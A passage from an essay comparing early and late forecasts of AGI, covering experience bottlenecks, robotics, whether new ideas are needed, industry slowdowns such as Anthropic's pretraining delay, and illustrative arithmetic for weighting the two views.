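Ord has a related argument that doesn't depend on AI being bad at anything. He imagines that AI improves itself inside a data center until it is superintelligent, and compares the result to a brilliant new college graduate. Any newspaper or bank would gladly hire the graduate, but only for an entry-level job. A new reporter hasn't yet published a story that angered powerful people, and a new manager hasn't lived through a recession. Apple wouldn't make even the brightest 21-year-old its chief executive, because the job requires relationships and knowledge of the company's culture that take years to build.

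Ord estimates that acquiring this experience could add between six months and 20 years, depending on the job. The AI Futures Project's detailed definition of TED-AI allows only three months for automating 95% of remote jobs, so if Ord is right, an AI could be cleverer than every human expert and still not meet the definition.

AI would have some advantages over the graduate. Copies working at thousands of companies could pool their experience, and developers could give them realistic simulations or records of how people do the work. Future systems may also learn more from each experience than current ones do. Ord accepts these points but replies that no number of copies can experience events that haven't happened yet. For example, studying every past recession wouldn't teach them how customers will behave in an economy that AI has changed.

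This argument could explain a large part of the gap. Under the institute's definition, AGI must outperform good professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, so it arrives only when AI has met that standard in the last one. If an extremely intelligent AI arrives in 2028 and one occupation takes another 20 years, AGI arrives in 2048, even if AI can do nearly all office work by 2032. However, the AI needs to be better at only 90% of the useful tasks in each occupation. Few jobs consist mostly of tasks that take decades of experience, so 20 years looks more like an upper limit than a likely delay.

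### Robots and slow adoption

HLMI and full automation of labor also include manual work, and robots are still well behind software. Developers can train robots partly in simulation, but eventually they have to test them in real kitchens and operating rooms, where practice can't run faster than real time.

A milestone that requires only feasibility is easier to reach, because nobody has to build enough robots to replace the workforce. For surgery, a robot that works better than a surgeon and costs less would be enough. The cost requirement may still delay the milestone, because companies often learn to make machines cheaply only by making many of them.

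People who expect AI to automate its own research reply that if AI becomes much better at research, it can also design better robots and better ways to train them. That could shorten the wait considerably, but building and testing would still take time. Physical work is a good reason to expect HLMI well after TED-AI, but it can't explain why the institute's experts put AGI in 2050, because the question they answered didn't include physical work.

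Many people who doubt that AI will change the world soon mainly expect adoption to be slow. Most capability forecasts don't cover adoption, so slow adoption is no reason to push those forecasts later.

Slow adoption can still matter indirectly. If AI can learn some jobs only by doing them, it won't become good at those jobs until employers let it try. Adoption also produces the revenue that companies spend on chips, so slow adoption could leave them with less computing power for research. And the institute's panelists may not agree that AGI exists until they have seen it work in a wide range of occupations.

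### Whether present methods are enough

Some experts expect a late date because they think AI needs a new idea. In a survey published in March 2025 by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

The survey asked about a method, not a year, though its result is often quoted as a forecast. Someone could expect AGI in 2030 and still agree with the majority if they thought researchers would find the missing idea by 2029. The phrase "current approaches" is also vague. In early 2025 it might have meant only larger language models, or also the reinforcement learning and long chains of reasoning that have produced much of the progress since. A respondent who had only larger models in mind might consider today's systems proof that something new was needed. The survey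 also came before nearly all the results that surprised forecasters in 2025 and 2026, so it is poor evidence of what the same people think now.

Ord asks whether progress now needs only hill climbing, in which researchers make small changes and keep the ones that help, or also needs rare creative ideas. His examples of such ideas are connectionism, which holds that networks of simple units can learn, and the idea that intelligence is a kind of compression. Current models may be able to do the hill climbing, but he thinks they haven't yet shown they can come up with ideas that important. If hill climbing is enough, he thinks growth could be explosive.

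Suppose, as a rough illustration, that human-level machine intelligence needs two more ideas of that importance, and that researchers find one every ten years on average, at unpredictable times. The median wait for both is then about 17 years, until 2043. If AI makes such discoveries three times as frequent, the median wait falls to less than six years. If AI only writes the code for testing ideas, and people still have to think of them, the wait may hardly change.

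Ord gives two reasons why AI might help people with this kind of thinking less than their productivity figures suggest. A researcher who gives AI a four-hour task doesn't gain the understanding that comes from doing it. And many scientific breakthroughs come after sleep or a break, which AI can't speed up. Both reasons matter much less if AI can find the ideas itself.

People who expect an early date often point out that evolution produced human intelligence without understanding it, so deep ideas can't be strictly necessary. But evolution needed hundreds of millions of years and an enormous number of animals. Its success shows that a path exists, but is little evidence of whether today's methods will find one within ten years.

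The computation bottleneck could also delay human-level machine intelligence, mainly by limiting how much AI research can accelerate. An expert who dismisses this bottleneck could still expect a long wait for experience, new ideas or robots.

### Slowing down on purpose

People could also choose to develop AI more slowly. In September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing extremely fast since about the summer and that companies must slow down. *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed with him the same day. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, had disagreed two days earlier.

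In November, Amodei (2026) proposed legislation and announced some voluntary steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He still opposes a complete stop, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because it might let authoritarian states build advanced AI first.

One of Anthropic's steps was to delay pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model. According to a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), the delay is at least six weeks, from November to January, and gives the company time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its files. Amodei calls the delay very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

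Anthropic's delay of pretraining until January probably has little effect on the dates in this section. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that it puts off dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though he thinks the model behind this estimate slightly underestimates the effect. Anthropic did not stop its other research, so staff can keep improving their algorithms with the help of existing models, and pretraining will benefit from what they learn in the meantime.

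Amodei's proposed waiting period would have a larger effect. After developing a much more capable model, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. Lifland estimated how the proposed waiting period would affect two milestones, and *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimated the effect on superintelligence.

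| Waiting period | Delay to Superhuman AI Researcher | Delay to TED-AI | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | About 2 months (for 60–90 days) | 3.5 to 5 months (for 60–90 days) | 126 days |

The delay grows over time because each new generation of AI comes from research that used slightly older models. Gould and Bostock explain that it stays fairly small because researchers can keep using the best model that has finished its waiting period, which is only slightly behind. Both sets of estimates come from the AI Futures Project's model, so any mistake in it would affect both. Lifland's figures for 60 to 90 days also assume the rule starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement, which he considers generous.

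Measures like these could move an early forecast by months, but they can't explain a gap of 20 years. A long international halt could add that much. Lifland thinks making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, and that this would probably require an agreement with China. The July signatories say the technical and political tools for slowing the whole industry don't exist yet.

The AI Futures Project's forecasts assume that nobody slows AI development down, so they are earlier than unconditional forecasts would be. Suppose someone gives TED-AI a 50% chance of arriving before 2028 if nobody slows down, and a 20% chance to a slowdown long enough to prevent it. Their overall forecast is then 40% (0.8 × 50%). The institute's panelists answered without that condition, so their dates should already include the chance they give to a halt, a war or a shortage of chips.

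### Giving weight to both views

A reader who can't decide between the early and late views can give each one a weight. The following numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose the early view gives human-level machine intelligence a 90% chance of arriving by the end of 2036, and the late view gives it 15%. If w is the weight on the early view, the combined chance is

0.90w + 0.15(1 − w) = 0.15 + 0.75w.

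With a weight of 30% on the early view, this comes to 37.5%.

| Weight on the early view | Chance by the end of 2036 |
|---|---|
| 10% | 22.5% |
| 30% | 37.5% |
| 47% | 50% |
| 70% | 67.5% |

A reader needs to give the early view a weight of only about 47% to expect an even chance of human-level machine intelligence within ten years, by 2036. The weight can be below half because the late view also includes some chance of an early date.

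The weight the early view needs to bring the median within ten years depends on the milestone. If the milestone includes manual work, someone who holds the early view might give it only a 60% chance by 2036. Even if the late view's estimate stays at 15%, the early view then needs a weight of 78%.

New evidence should change the weights. Suppose a reader who gives the early view a 30% weight learns something twice as likely if that view is right as if it is wrong. The odds go from 30:70 to 60:70, which raises the weight to 46% and brings the median almost to 2036. METR's assessment might be evidence of that strength for a reader who trusts it, but much weaker evidence for one who thinks Anthropic's extra computing power explains the acceleration.

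Even a fairly small weight on the early view makes very early dates worth taking seriously. Someone who thinks there is a 30% chance that the AI Futures Project is right should give TED-AI at least a 10% chance of arriving before 2028, barring a deliberate slowdown, because 30% of the group's lowest figure, 35%, is 10.5%. That person's median could still be much later. If the early view's probability is nearly 100% by then, the combined probability reaches 50% when the late view's probability reaches about 29%. On the figures from the institute's experts, including their 20% chance of no AGI this century, that happens around 2044.
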